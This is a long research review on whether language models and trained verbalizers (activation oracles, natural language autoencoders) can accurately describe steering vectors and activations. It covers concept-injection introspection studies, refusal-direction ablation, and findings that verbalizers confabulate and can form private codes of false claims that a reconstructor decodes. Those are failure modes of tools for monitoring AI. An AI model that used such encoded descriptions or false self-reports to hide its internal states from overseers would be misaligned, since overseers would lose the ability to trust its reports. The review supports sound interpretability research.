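The training answers for the "like" word came from the instruction "In your answer, use the word 'like' as much as possible." The effect therefore has a short English description, but Gemma never gave it. Gemma listed "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone" as synonyms for the new word. When asked to describe the responses, it mentioned a focus on individual elements and short, isolated thoughts.

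Gemma's replies were full of the behaviour. One began "Okay, so, like, I'm trying to explain why I'm, like, responding this way". None of the 12 replies mentions the behaviour, but in its condensed instruction Gemini tells the reader to use fillers such as "like" and "you know?". Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini noticed the behaviour in the replies. If so, even the 32% overstates what Gemma could report, because part of it comes from a stronger model seeing samples of the behaviour.

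The 100% for flattery has the same problem. When asked to characterise the responses, Gemma described them as robotic and overly formal in one reply and as playful in two others. Its answers about its tone came closer, with promises to acknowledge the user's "exceptional intellect". Gemini's instruction begins with a warm compliment about the user's intelligence. Gemini could have taken this from those promises or from the many compliments Gemma was giving at the time.

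The odd synonyms may come from the embeddings that training started from. Hewitt and colleagues initialised the "like" word with the embedding of "single", and all five of its synonyms are close to "single" in meaning. They also initialised the flattery word with "single", and its synonyms included "unique" and "individual". They initialised the short-answer word with "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". So Gemma may have been partly describing the initial embedding instead of what training changed.

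*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) provides similar evidence from a model that handles both images and text. The paper trained a soft prompt, a short sequence of learned vectors used in place of words, to improve object detection. When asked directly what these vectors meant, the model treated them as the closest ordinary token, usually the one their training had started from.

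*Prompt Waywardness* (2021) hypothesizes that, for any task and any text, even a text that contradicts the task, some soft prompt lies closer to that text than to any other and still performs the task nearly as well as the best soft prompt. This would explain how a vector can be near a word and do something unrelated. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026), which trains a separate model to describe soft prompts in words, reviews later work that supports this hypothesis and finds that nearest-token readings are often misleading or uninformative.

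However, the starting word doesn't always dominate. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) repeated the method on Mistral 7B Instruct, starting from the word "general". For a word trained on answers suited to schoolchildren, the model gave the synonyms "childlike", "innocent", "uncomplicated" and "simple", which most people would accept as descriptions of such answers.

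### Why a true description can score low

The model may be unable to follow a true description. We can't tell how much this matters for the "like" word, because Hewitt and colleagues don't report what Gemma does with the original instruction. They did put ten examples of the behaviour in the prompt. Gemma then closed 13% of the gap, while the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro closed 83% and Gemini-2.5-Flash 140%. Gemma can produce the behaviour, since the learned word scored 103%, but it seems bad at picking it up from text, so even a perfect description might have scored well below 100%.

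Park and colleagues trained one word on answers of under 50 words and another on the answers for schoolchildren. They then ran the missing control by giving the ordinary model the instructions that had generated the training data.

| What Mistral 7B received | Short answers | Answers for schoolchildren |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original instruction | 94.8% | 85.7% |
| The learned word | 95.5% | 69.2% |

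The original instruction defines the behaviour, so it's hard to think of a better description, but it closed only 86% of the gap for the schoolchildren's answers. Part of the reason may be that GPT-4o-mini wrote the training answers and Mistral can't fully match them. A verbalizer's description that scored 80% here would be close to the best we could expect from this model. Both that description and the original instruction would fail a fixed pass mark of 90%.

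The model may also follow a true description at a different intensity. "Detailed" is a reasonable synonym for the long-answer word, but asking Gemma for a detailed answer made its replies slightly shorter. Its default answers already ran to 778 words, so they may already have counted as detailed. "Lengthy" closed 13% of the gap and "voluminous" 24%. All three words point in roughly the right direction, and their scores differ mainly because Gemma associates them with different lengths. The same problem can arise with a steering vector, because its effect depends on an adjustable strength and a phrase like "somewhat formal" has no such setting.

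### Why a false description can score high

The original instruction for wrong answers was to give a reply that was factually wrong, fatally flawed or otherwise incorrect. In Gemini's condensed description, the instruction is instead to give a randomly selected word or a random string of characters, avoid complete sentences, and perhaps refuse to engage. Replies to this description averaged 9.3 for wrongness, against 7.8 for the learned word and 7.6 for the training answers, which is where the 127% comes from.

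The likely explanation is that the rating was too narrow. A random string is not a correct answer, so a judge that looks only for wrongness should rate it highly. But the learned word can also produce a coherent wrong answer, which nobody would expect from the description. In one questionnaire reply, for example, Gemma excitedly announced a new way to measure the water in a glass, using a really big spoon.

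One sentence in Gemma's output was closer to the truth, describing the responses as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt", but Gemini's summary left it out. So the 127% is a score for Gemini's summary, which was a worse description than the sentence it omitted.

A measure can also miss false details in a description that is otherwise true. The instruction for the single-sentence word allows "an exact quote" as the answer, although the original instruction doesn't mention quotes. Counting sentences can't detect this error, so a score of 98% doesn't confirm every claim in the description.

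A second measure, of answer quality, can catch some of these cases. Park and colleagues worried that their answers might be short because they were useless, so they had GPT-4o-mini rate every reply for accuracy and relevance. The median was 9 out of 10 for every method. Wrong answers are meant to be inaccurate, but rating them for relevance and coherence would still separate a plausible mistake from a random string.

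A description can also score well because of the procedure that produced it. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* has its model describe objects while the soft prompt is active, then summarises those descriptions into an ordinary prompt. This prompt scored 12.5 for detection accuracy, but one made the same way without the soft prompt scored 12.2. What the soft prompt had learned therefore added only 0.3 points, though it added 4.1 on aerial images.

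Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma almost the same questions without the new word, but they used those replies only to give Gemini a comparison. They didn't turn the replies into a separate description and score it as a control. Such a description would probably have scored near zero for wrong answers, because Gemma rarely gives them by default. This control matters more for a vector that makes answers generally better, because almost any sensible instruction might have some of that effect.

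### Machine-only synonyms

The machine-only synonym "lack", which shortens Gemma's replies, came from a confabulation. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the single-sentence word, it said the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "lack" along with "absence", "void" and others. "Lack" closes 65% of the gap by the formula above. It also reduced Gemini-2.5-Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4.

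An unusual word in the request isn't enough to produce the same drop in the number of sentences. Asking for "a record answer" left the average at 42.8, almost exactly the default, and "a citation answer" only reduced it to 37.1. The number of words is more of a concern. Asking for "an accurate answer" cut replies from 787 words to 597, even though Hewitt and colleagues had chosen "accurate" as a neutral starting word. That cut is 27% of the gap for short answers, which makes the 36% for "exact" less impressive. A synonym's score is easier to interpret beside the scores of a few words unrelated to the target.

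"Lack" may capture the learned word's tone better than an explicit request for a single-sentence answer. In the blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt recalls that the explicit request didn't produce the terse tone that both "lack" and the learned word did. Asked for a lack answer on how to make tiramisu, Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers as one-word sentences and ended with "Repeat." The answer was terse but longer than one sentence, and Hewitt and colleagues scored only the number of sentences.

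*Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) had already used a search to find unintelligible prompts that produce similar behaviour to ordinary ones. Many of these "evil twins" also worked on other models. Unlike them, "lack" is an ordinary English word that the model itself suggested, but it too works on a second model. Testing a description on another model therefore can't replace asking people what they would expect from it.

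### An effect that examples failed to convey

A learned word that Hewitt and colleagues call "likely" is the strongest candidate for an effect without a usable description. They trained it on answers to which Gemini assigns a higher average probability than to a reference answer. They trained two other words with it, one for short answers and one for answers with more numbers. About 67% of replies met the "likely" criterion with the learned word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead.

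This compares a word with examples, not with a description. Hewitt and colleagues don't report a self-description of the "likely" word or a test of a plain request. Examples also worked badly on Gemma for effects that are easy to name, closing only 30% of the gap for flattery and 13% for "like". The effect of the "likely" word can be described accurately in English as making Gemini assign the answer a higher probability. Gemma would probably score badly with that description, because it can't look up Gemini's probabilities.

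Much of the effect may also just be brevity. With the learned word for short answers, 72% of replies met the "likely" criterion, more than with the "likely" word itself, and 63% of the replies to the "likely" word were short. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the model isn't just being brief, because only 4% of replies were short when they asked for answers that were both likely and numerical. In that case, 24% of replies met the "likely" criterion, compared with 10% for the numerical word alone, which produced about as few short replies, so the "likely" word did add something. However, the share of replies with more numbers also fell from 97% to 77% when the "likely" word was added, which might account for some of the gain. "Short" would therefore score highly as a description of "likely" while missing any effect beyond brevity.

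### The same test on a steering vector

*We're talking past our models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies learned words to actual steering vectors. It builds an "evil" vector for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a difference of means, collects the steered model's replies, and trains a new word on them. Asked about this word, Qwen described something that a second model summarised as masochistic existential dread, with evil as a minor element.

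To test this, the post prompts the ordinary model for replies that are "dreadful but not evil" and measures them in two ways. The first is the projection, which is how far an unsteered model's average activation lies in the direction of the "evil" vector when it reads the replies. The description passes this test, since the projection was about the same for the dreadful replies as for the steered ones. It fails the second test, a judge's rating for evil out of 100, in which the steered replies got 92.89 and the dreadful ones got 18.71.

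The test doesn't establish the post's conclusion that the vector is better explained as dread that leads to evil when the model expresses it freely. The prompt explicitly excluded evil, so the low rating doesn't show what "dreadful" would do by itself. The projection is also limited, because it measures how closely the replies resemble the vector inside the model, whereas the target is a change in behaviour. The rating measures only one aspect of behaviour and wouldn't detect dread at all. The measures disagreed less for a "sycophancy" vector, which Qwen described as warmth. A prompt for warm but not sycophantic replies lowered the sycophancy rating from 89.13 to 55.37.

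One way to avoid choosing a single trait is to ask how probable the description makes the steered replies as a whole:

L(d) = average of log p(y | q, d)

where q is a question, y is the steered model's reply to it, and p is the probability that the unsteered model gives to y when it receives q and the description d. Melamed and colleagues find their evil twins by maximising a likelihood of this kind. The description of wrong answers as random strings should do badly here, because it makes coherent mistakes improbable, and so should a description that produces answers of 23 words where the target has 54. But L(d) also penalises a description for leaving out accidental habits of wording that nobody would want in it, and machine-only synonyms can still score well. Like the gap score, it has to be compared with the value for a description that people already know to be right.

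## When a model fails to report an effect it could describe

A steered model may deny noticing anything, or name the wrong thing, even when one word would describe the vector's effect. The clearest evidence comes from concept injection, the method Lindsey used, because the researcher builds each vector from a named concept and so knows the right answer. If the vector for "bread" makes the model talk about bread, then "bread" describes its effect, and the verbalizer has failed if the model's report doesn't identify it.

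### How concept injection works

After explaining the experiment to the model, Lindsey adds the vector just before asking about injected thoughts and leaves it on while the model replies. A second model grades the reply, which has to be coherent, claim detection before mentioning the concept, and name the right concept.

The rule about order exists because steering makes a model talk about the concept anyway, and the model could then infer the answer from its own words. In one reply, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, used the word "amphitheaters" where it made no sense, and then correctly identified amphitheaters as the injected thought. This counts as a failure in a study of introspection, but whether the effect is describable depends only on whether the description is correct, and here it was. The 20% success rate for Opus 4.1 may therefore understate how often it gave a correct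 description.

Lindsey also checked whether the model reports detecting a concept only because doing so lets it talk about that concept. A variant of the prompt allowed the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

### Noticing a vector and naming it

Later studies repeated the test on open models and scored noticing separately from naming. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* and Lederman and Mahowald used text-only prompts. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested six models that also accept images and showed them a blank grey image during the injection.

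| Study | Model | Concepts | Notices a vector | Names the concept | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, strength 2 | Gemma-3-27B | 500 | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 821 | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 821 | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B | 150 | 44.7% | 31.3% | 3 of 972 |
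| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | 150 | 61.3% | 3.3% | 0 of 151 |

The rows aren't directly comparable. Lederman and Mahowald's figures exclude incoherent replies and come from the best layer for each task, which for Qwen is layer 30 for noticing and layer 70 for naming. The two also ran few control trials, and with no false positives in 30 trials, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 10%. But every model noticed vectors more often than it named them, and Qwen3-VL-8B noticed most of them while naming almost none.

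Lederman and Mahowald ran three further experiments to find out how noticing a vector and naming its concept are related. In the first, they made the model say the concept's name before the question, where it would normally have said "Ok". Qwen's naming rate rose by at most 17.7 points, from 6.1% to 23.8%, and its noticing rate by at most 11.4 points. In the second, they switched the vector off once the model began to reply. Qwen noticed about as many vectors as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at layer 50 or later. In the third, they measured how far into the reply the guesses appeared. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, and correct ones after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words for injections at layer 35.

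They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and that correct names come from the vector gradually pushing the reply towards the concept. Anyone who wants a description should therefore keep the vector on while the model answers and allow it more than a few words.

The wording of the question can matter even more. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used the same vectors with a prompt that asked for the first word that came to mind and didn't mention injected thoughts. Gemma-3-27B named the concept in 3.3% of these trials, compared with 31.3% when the prompt asked about injected thoughts. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B showed the reverse pattern, naming 21.3% of concepts when asked for the first word and only 0.7% when asked about injected thoughts. Asking Qwen3.5-4B only about injected thoughts would have missed nearly all the correct names it could give.

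### What a "yes" is worth

The vector may make the model more likely to answer yes to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this in Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how far the vector moved the model's preference from "No" toward "Yes" at 40 combinations of layer and strength. At the first layer and the highest strength, the preference moved by 3.19 logits (the model's raw scores for each token) when the question was about an injected thought, and by 3.22 when it was about something plainly false, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across all 40 combinations, the two shifts correlated at r = 0.999. Without a vector, the model preferred "No" by 3.96 logits, so even the larger shift would usually have left its answer unchanged.

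The same model did much better on questions that it couldn't answer with a yes. When Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked which one, it chose correctly up to 88% of the time, where chance is 10%. It also identified which of two sentences had the stronger injection with up to 83% accuracy. Both abilities disappeared when the vector was injected in later layers. So the model had usable information about the vector that its yes/no answers didn't show, although neither task required it to say what the vector was about.

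Larger models don't seem to have such a general bias towards yes. In Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' control, injection never changed any of Gemma's correct "no" answers to 100 factual questions. But Lederman and Mahowald found that questions closer to the original can still elicit false claims. At one layer and strength where Qwen3-235B did well on the main test, it also claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands.

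Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even when a model reliably answers "yes" to whether a thought was injected, it may only be detecting that something is odd. They added trials with no vector, where the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these as injected thoughts. When they gave the models a third option, a manipulation of the prompt, the models still couldn't reliably distinguish it from an injected thought.

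The possibility that a model answers correctly without introspecting is a serious problem for claims about introspection, but it matters less for testing whether the model can describe a steering vector. A model that says only "yes" hasn't described the vector, whatever caused the answer. If it names the right concept, the description is correct even if the model produced it without introspecting.

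### Where the default "No" comes from

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces the denials in Gemma-3-27B to a specific group of features. A feature here is a component of a layer's computation that responds to some recognisable pattern. The paper calls the 200 features that push the answer hardest towards "No" gates. Many of them normally respond to text in or just before a negative answer. The gates tend to be most active when there is no vector, and adding a vector or its negative suppresses them. This suppression comes from many thousands of features in earlier layers, each responding weakly to certain kinds of vector. If together they don't suppress the gates enough, the model answers "No".

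The paper tested this by resetting the gates to the values they have without a vector, while leaving the vector in place. The noticing rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The paper also measured forced naming, in which the model has to complete a reply that begins "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about". Resetting the gates reduced the rate of correct names only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Gemma with its gates reset therefore denied noticing most vectors, but still named almost half of them correctly when it had to give a name.

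In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They steered the model only while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the vector and asked about it, so the model had to rely on what it had stored earlier. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without a vector and 0.3% after an injection, so the model's answers didn't suggest that it had noticed anything.

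They then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which token would be most likely at that point. In layers 58 to 62 of 64, the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection, and the last two or three layers lowered it again. Lederman and Mahowald saw the same pattern in their much larger models. In trials where the model answered no, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in trials without a vector.

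### What elicitation recovers

If the model already has the information, it should be able to report more of it without being taught any new concepts. The explanatory prompt already helps it do so. When Lindsey left that prompt out and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the model said yes 42% of the time with injection and 20% without, but only 2 of 50 replies hinted at the injected concept.

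Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a document explaining how it could access its earlier activations, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while the false-positive rate rose only to 0.8%. The model also became better at picking the injected concept from a list of nine. Its choices gave 1.05 bits of information about the concept, up from 0.61, out of a maximum of 3.17.

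No single prompt works for every model. The same document raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy to 88.6% but lowered Llama-3.3-70B's from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* changed the model instead of the prompt. Its first intervention removed the refusal direction, the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Models without this direction refuse much less. The hypothesis was that training a model to refuse also teaches it to deny having thoughts. At strength 2, removing the direction raised the noticing rate from 10.8% to 63.8%. The false-positive rate rose from zero to 7.3%, so a general increase in yes answers can explain only a small part of the gain.

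Gemma also named the vector correctly more often, in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. But the share of noticed vectors that it named correctly fell slightly, from 43% to 38%. Removing refusals therefore seems to stop the model from denying that it noticed anything, but it doesn't make it better at identifying what it noticed.

The second intervention permanently adds one extra vector to the model. It was trained on 400 concepts to make the model answer "yes" and name the concept after an injection, and answer "no" otherwise. On 100 concepts it hadn't been trained on, noticing rose by 74.7 percentage points, correct naming by 54.7 and forced naming by 21.9, with no false positives. This involves training, so it is more than a better way of asking. But the added vector is the same for every concept and wasn't trained on those 100, so it must mostly make the model more likely to report information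 it already had.

Training the model itself can also get it to report injected thoughts. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B, a much smaller model than most of those above, to do this. The fine-tuned model correctly named a volcano vector, although volcanoes weren't among its training concepts.

### How much a silence can show

Suppose that one in ten of the vectors a researcher might test is ineffable (a made-up figure), and that the model names a describable vector with probability p. If it fails to name a vector once, the probability that the vector is ineffable becomes

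0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − p))

At Gemma's original naming rate of 4.6%, a failure raises the probability from 10% to 10.4%. Removing the refusal direction increases the naming rate to 24.1%, and a failure then raises the probability from 10% to 12.8%. Even at the 71.2% rate that Rivera and Africa reached by fine-tuning a different model, a failure raises it only to 27.8%.

Asking again helps less than one might expect, because models fail on the same concepts repeatedly. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* ran 100 trials for each of its 500 concepts at strength 4. Gemma detected 38.2% of injections on average, but it detected at least 90% for 55 concepts and none for 63. At least 12.6% of these nameable concepts therefore went unreported in all 100 trials. If the probability of ineffability starts at the same made-up 10%, a hundred failures in a row would raise it to at most 47%.

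The concepts that models miss aren't especially hard to describe. Gemma never detected "silk", "pillows" or "irony". In one of its denials under the "irony" vector, it compared itself to a character in a philosophical joke, so the vector was apparently affecting the reply. Gemma did best on vivid, concrete things like garlic and thunderstorms, whereas Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Whether a model reports a concept may therefore depend more on the model than on the concept.

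Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B identify concepts from a list. In the condition where it did best, it recognised "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but it never recognised "cats" or "bread". They had already checked that the cat vector made the model talk about cats when they applied it during generation, so the model failed to report a real effect even though the obvious name for it was on the list.

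### Styles and dispositions

Nearly all of this evidence is about nouns, which are an easy case for self-report. A bread vector makes the word "bread" more likely, so the model can name the effect just by showing it. But a flattery vector makes the model flatter the user, which it can do without writing the word "flattery". Success on nouns and the gains from better elicitation may therefore not carry over to styles and dispositions.

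If models are worse at reporting dispositions than nouns, as this objection suggests, then a model's silence about a disposition is even weaker evidence that the disposition is ineffable. The objection also limits what we can conclude when elicitation works well. Suppose a researcher gets a model to name 95% of injected nouns, but the model reports nothing about an unknown vector that changes its manner. The 95% rate doesn't measure how often the model would have reported a manner that has a name.

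Some results for styles and dispositions are encouraging. Lindsey built one vector by contrasting a prompt in capital letters with a control prompt, and Opus 4.1 immediately noticed the vector and related it to loudness or shouting. That example was hand-picked, and Lindsey leaves open whether models can recognise injected propensities or preferences. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) used single steering vectors to reproduce behaviours that models had learned in fine-tuning, such as writing insecure code. The vectors also reproduced the models' ability to describe those behaviours. Lindsey cites a similar result by Wang and colleagues for risk-seeking choices.

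*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compared risk-taking vectors from different sources, measuring their effects in standard deviations of the effects that control vectors produced. Vectors built from the model's own choices moved its behaviour by a median of 42.1 but its self-reports by only 1.8, no more than control vectors might. Vectors built from task instructions moved behaviour less, by a median of 6.2, but clearly changed self-reports, with a median shift of 33.4 on a questionnaire about risk-taking. Whether a model reports a disposition may therefore depend on whether researchers built the vector from instructions or from the model's choices.

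It's less clear that the model was wrong not to report the effect of the vectors built from its choices. These vectors kept only 7% of their effect on a different risky task, so "I take more risks" would have described them poorly, and the model couldn't give a more specific description on a general questionnaire.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) took a vector from each of three behaviours that models had learned in training, injected it into the original model, and asked that model 12 questions about its behaviour. Only one vector, for a behaviour involving German cities, made the model more likely to name the right behaviour, raising the hit rate by 0.25. A logit-lens reading showed less task-specific content in the other two vectors, or none, so the model may have failed to report those behaviours because the vectors didn't carry them.

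## When a trained verbalizer describes what is not in the vector

A steered model that can't report a vector usually denies that anything is there. Trained verbalizers instead write a fluent description of almost any vector, and much of that description can be false. This is partly because neither of the two main training methods does much to teach them to leave out what they can't read.

### How researchers train activation oracles

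Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on questions whose answers they already knew from the text behind the activations. Some questions were about a hidden instruction. For example, if a model was told to talk like a pirate, the oracle received activations from the conversation and had to answer a question about the assistant's tone. The rest of the training was yes/no classification and guessing nearby text, and guessing made up about 60% of all examples.

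At each placeholder token, the activation v changes the oracle's own activation h to

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The added part always has the same length as h, so a meaningless vector is added at the same strength as a meaningful one. In training, every vector comes from a real text and every question has an answer. An oracle is therefore never trained to reply that a vector contains nothing to describe.

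Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained oracles and saw them hallucinate confidently. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an unrelated explanation about a brand name being memorable. They find such inventions harder to spot than an NLA's, because the question gives the oracle something to build a plausible answer around. Rewording a question changed the oracles' scores by up to 10%.

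*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that publicly released oracles often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and hallucinated when pushed to be specific. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that better training data modestly reduced both vagueness and hallucination. The data included text the target model had written and questions that an oracle can't answer just by reconstructing nearby text.

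### How researchers train NLAs

An NLA needs no questions or answers. Its two halves, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, learn to minimise the average squared error between an activation h and the activation R(z) rebuilt from its description z:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

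FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

Both halves start as copies of the target model. A plain copy writes nonsense at first because it has never received an activation from a later layer in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both halves a warm start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They then trained the verbalizer to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This gave an FVE of about 0.3–0.4.

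After the warm start, reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer further. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and the descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation most accurately earn the highest reward. The reconstructor keeps training on the new descriptions, while a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its warm-start style. FVE rises to 0.6–0.8 during this training.

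False claims could enter at either stage of training. In the warm start, Opus summarizes the whole snippet, but the verbalizer gets only one activation. If a summary mentions a name that the activation doesn't contain, the verbalizer can only learn to guess names. The reward in the later stage doesn't measure whether claims are true. A false claim doesn't lower the reward if it has no effect on the reconstruction, and it can raise the reward if the reconstructor has learned to use it.

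### How often the descriptions are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller model check each claim against that text. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training. Most of the false claims were at least related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

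Two signs help separate true claims from false ones, though neither is reliable for a single claim. First, deleting a true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Second, true claims were more likely to recur when the NLA was run on each of the last ten tokens of a text.

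Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained NLAs on three open models and found that confabulation increased during training. Their index, which combines the share of unsupported claims with the number of writing defects, correlated with FVE at 0.78 to 0.96. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so this doesn't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation. But neither their result nor Anthropic's flat rate suggests that more training of the same kind will remove confabulation.

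They also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text. Yet a second model, given only these descriptions, picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. A description can therefore contain a lot of information about an activation even if most of its claims fail a fact-check.

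We should be careful when applying these rates to steering vectors, because the judges checked claims against the text the model was reading. Suppose we add the "bread" vector while a model reads about tax law, and the NLA mentions bread. A judge who sees only the text would call this a confabulation, even though the NLA correctly identified the vector we added.

The same problem may explain a side effect that Bazzani and Mossing found. Penalising false claims throughout training had made their descriptions vague, so they rewarded accuracy only in a final phase of 50 training steps. A judge compared each claim with the text and several continuations that the model might have written. The descriptions became substantially more accurate without becoming much vaguer, but the NLA became worse at naming injected concepts. A verbalizer trained to make only claims that the text supports may be less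 likely to mention a concept that came from somewhere else.

### Why a false description can rebuild an activation

Lek and colleagues cite an experiment showing how little FVE depends on truth. The researchers trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B in the same way, except that they asked Claude to fill the warm-start summaries for one of them with false statements. One such statement placed the origin of a Latin American textile art in 14th-century Portugal. Claude then judged which of the NLAs' claims were plausible, meaning true of the text.

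| Warm start | FVE after warm start | FVE at the end | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reached nearly the same FVE as the first, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Even in the ordinary NLA, the share of plausible claims fell by almost two thirds while FVE rose. A high FVE is therefore no evidence that any particular claim in a description is true.

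A high FVE is still evidence that the description contains some information about the activation, but a few true words may be enough to supply it. Even when told to make everything up, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly. In another run, the researchers kept only the last paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes the final token, and still reached an FVE of 0.67. They used one fairly small model and little training data, so the figures may differ for larger NLAs.

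A description of a steered activation can therefore have a high FVE even if it omits the steering vector entirely. Suppose the vector is at right angles to everything else in the activation and accounts for a tenth of the activation's squared distance from the average. A description that captured everything else perfectly but left out the vector would have an FVE of 0.9.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested 1,517 specific claims from one of Anthropic's released NLAs by changing them one at a time to a false alternative and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. It got noticeably worse for only about 2% of the claims. This is a lower bound, since a similar test had only a 28% success rate at detecting a topic known to be in the activation. But even if the test missed the same share of the specific claims, the true figure would be below 10%.

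Deleting true claims hurts reconstruction, which is compatible with reconstruction depending mostly on the general topic. Deleting a claim about a Korean king also removes the topic of Korean kings, whereas replacing the king with a different one keeps it. Dingeto found that reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when the content words were masked, which also suggests that it depends mostly on the topic.

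In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Denamganaï used the reconstructor to judge whole descriptions. It ranked a description of the right activation above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but above a copy with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time. That is about 1.5 standard errors above the 50% expected by chance, so it could be luck. However, Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's original description was true. Many of the comparisons were probably between two partly false descriptions, which might make the reconstructor look worse at recognising truth than it is.

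Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests only whether a text contains enough information to identify an activation. Such a text can still be wrong about what the activation does, just as the nickname "Tiny" can identify the tallest person in a room.

A verbalizer's false claims can even become a code that its reconstructor learns to decode. Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories in which the truth of every claim was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on some false claims. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one trained separately, most of that dependence disappeared, but the dependence on true claims remained. The false claims had apparently taken on a meaning specific to the original verbalizer and reconstructor.

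It isn't clear whether large NLAs do this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French reduced FVE only slightly, which is evidence against codes that rely on exact wording. But paraphrasing preserves false claims, so a code of the kind Dingeto found could survive it. Dingeto attributes the released NLA's insensitivity mainly to specific facts being absent from the activation.

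### Why a true description can go unrewarded

Squared error can also fail to reward a true and informative claim. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations of length 1, pointing up, down, left and right. Suppose the verbalizer correctly describes one as "horizontal". This rules out half of the possibilities, but the average of left and right is zero, so the reconstructor can do no better than before. In general, if μ is the average of the activations that fit a description, the lowest possible error for a guess of length 1 is

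2 − 2‖μ‖

which is 2 both with and without the word "horizontal".

The fix was to give the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and reward the verbalizer for descriptions that helped remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" now identifies it as "right". On Gemma-3-12B, this method lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 77.8% with an ordinary NLA to 60.8%. The new descriptions were about as useful to a second model as the ordinary NLA's. So some confabulation results from the choice of reward and doesn't show that the activations are hard to describe.

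The way a score changes during training can indicate why information is missing from a description. Bazzani and Mossing followed several abilities over 500 training steps. Unlike the score for injected concepts, which kept rising for most of training, two others levelled off or fell:

- The NLA's ability to reveal a blog author's age stopped improving after 100 steps, and no change to the method helped. The activations may contain little information about age.
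- Its ability to reveal when a book was written improved early and then declined, even as reconstruction kept improving. The information was there, but it was probably not worth mentioning for the reward.

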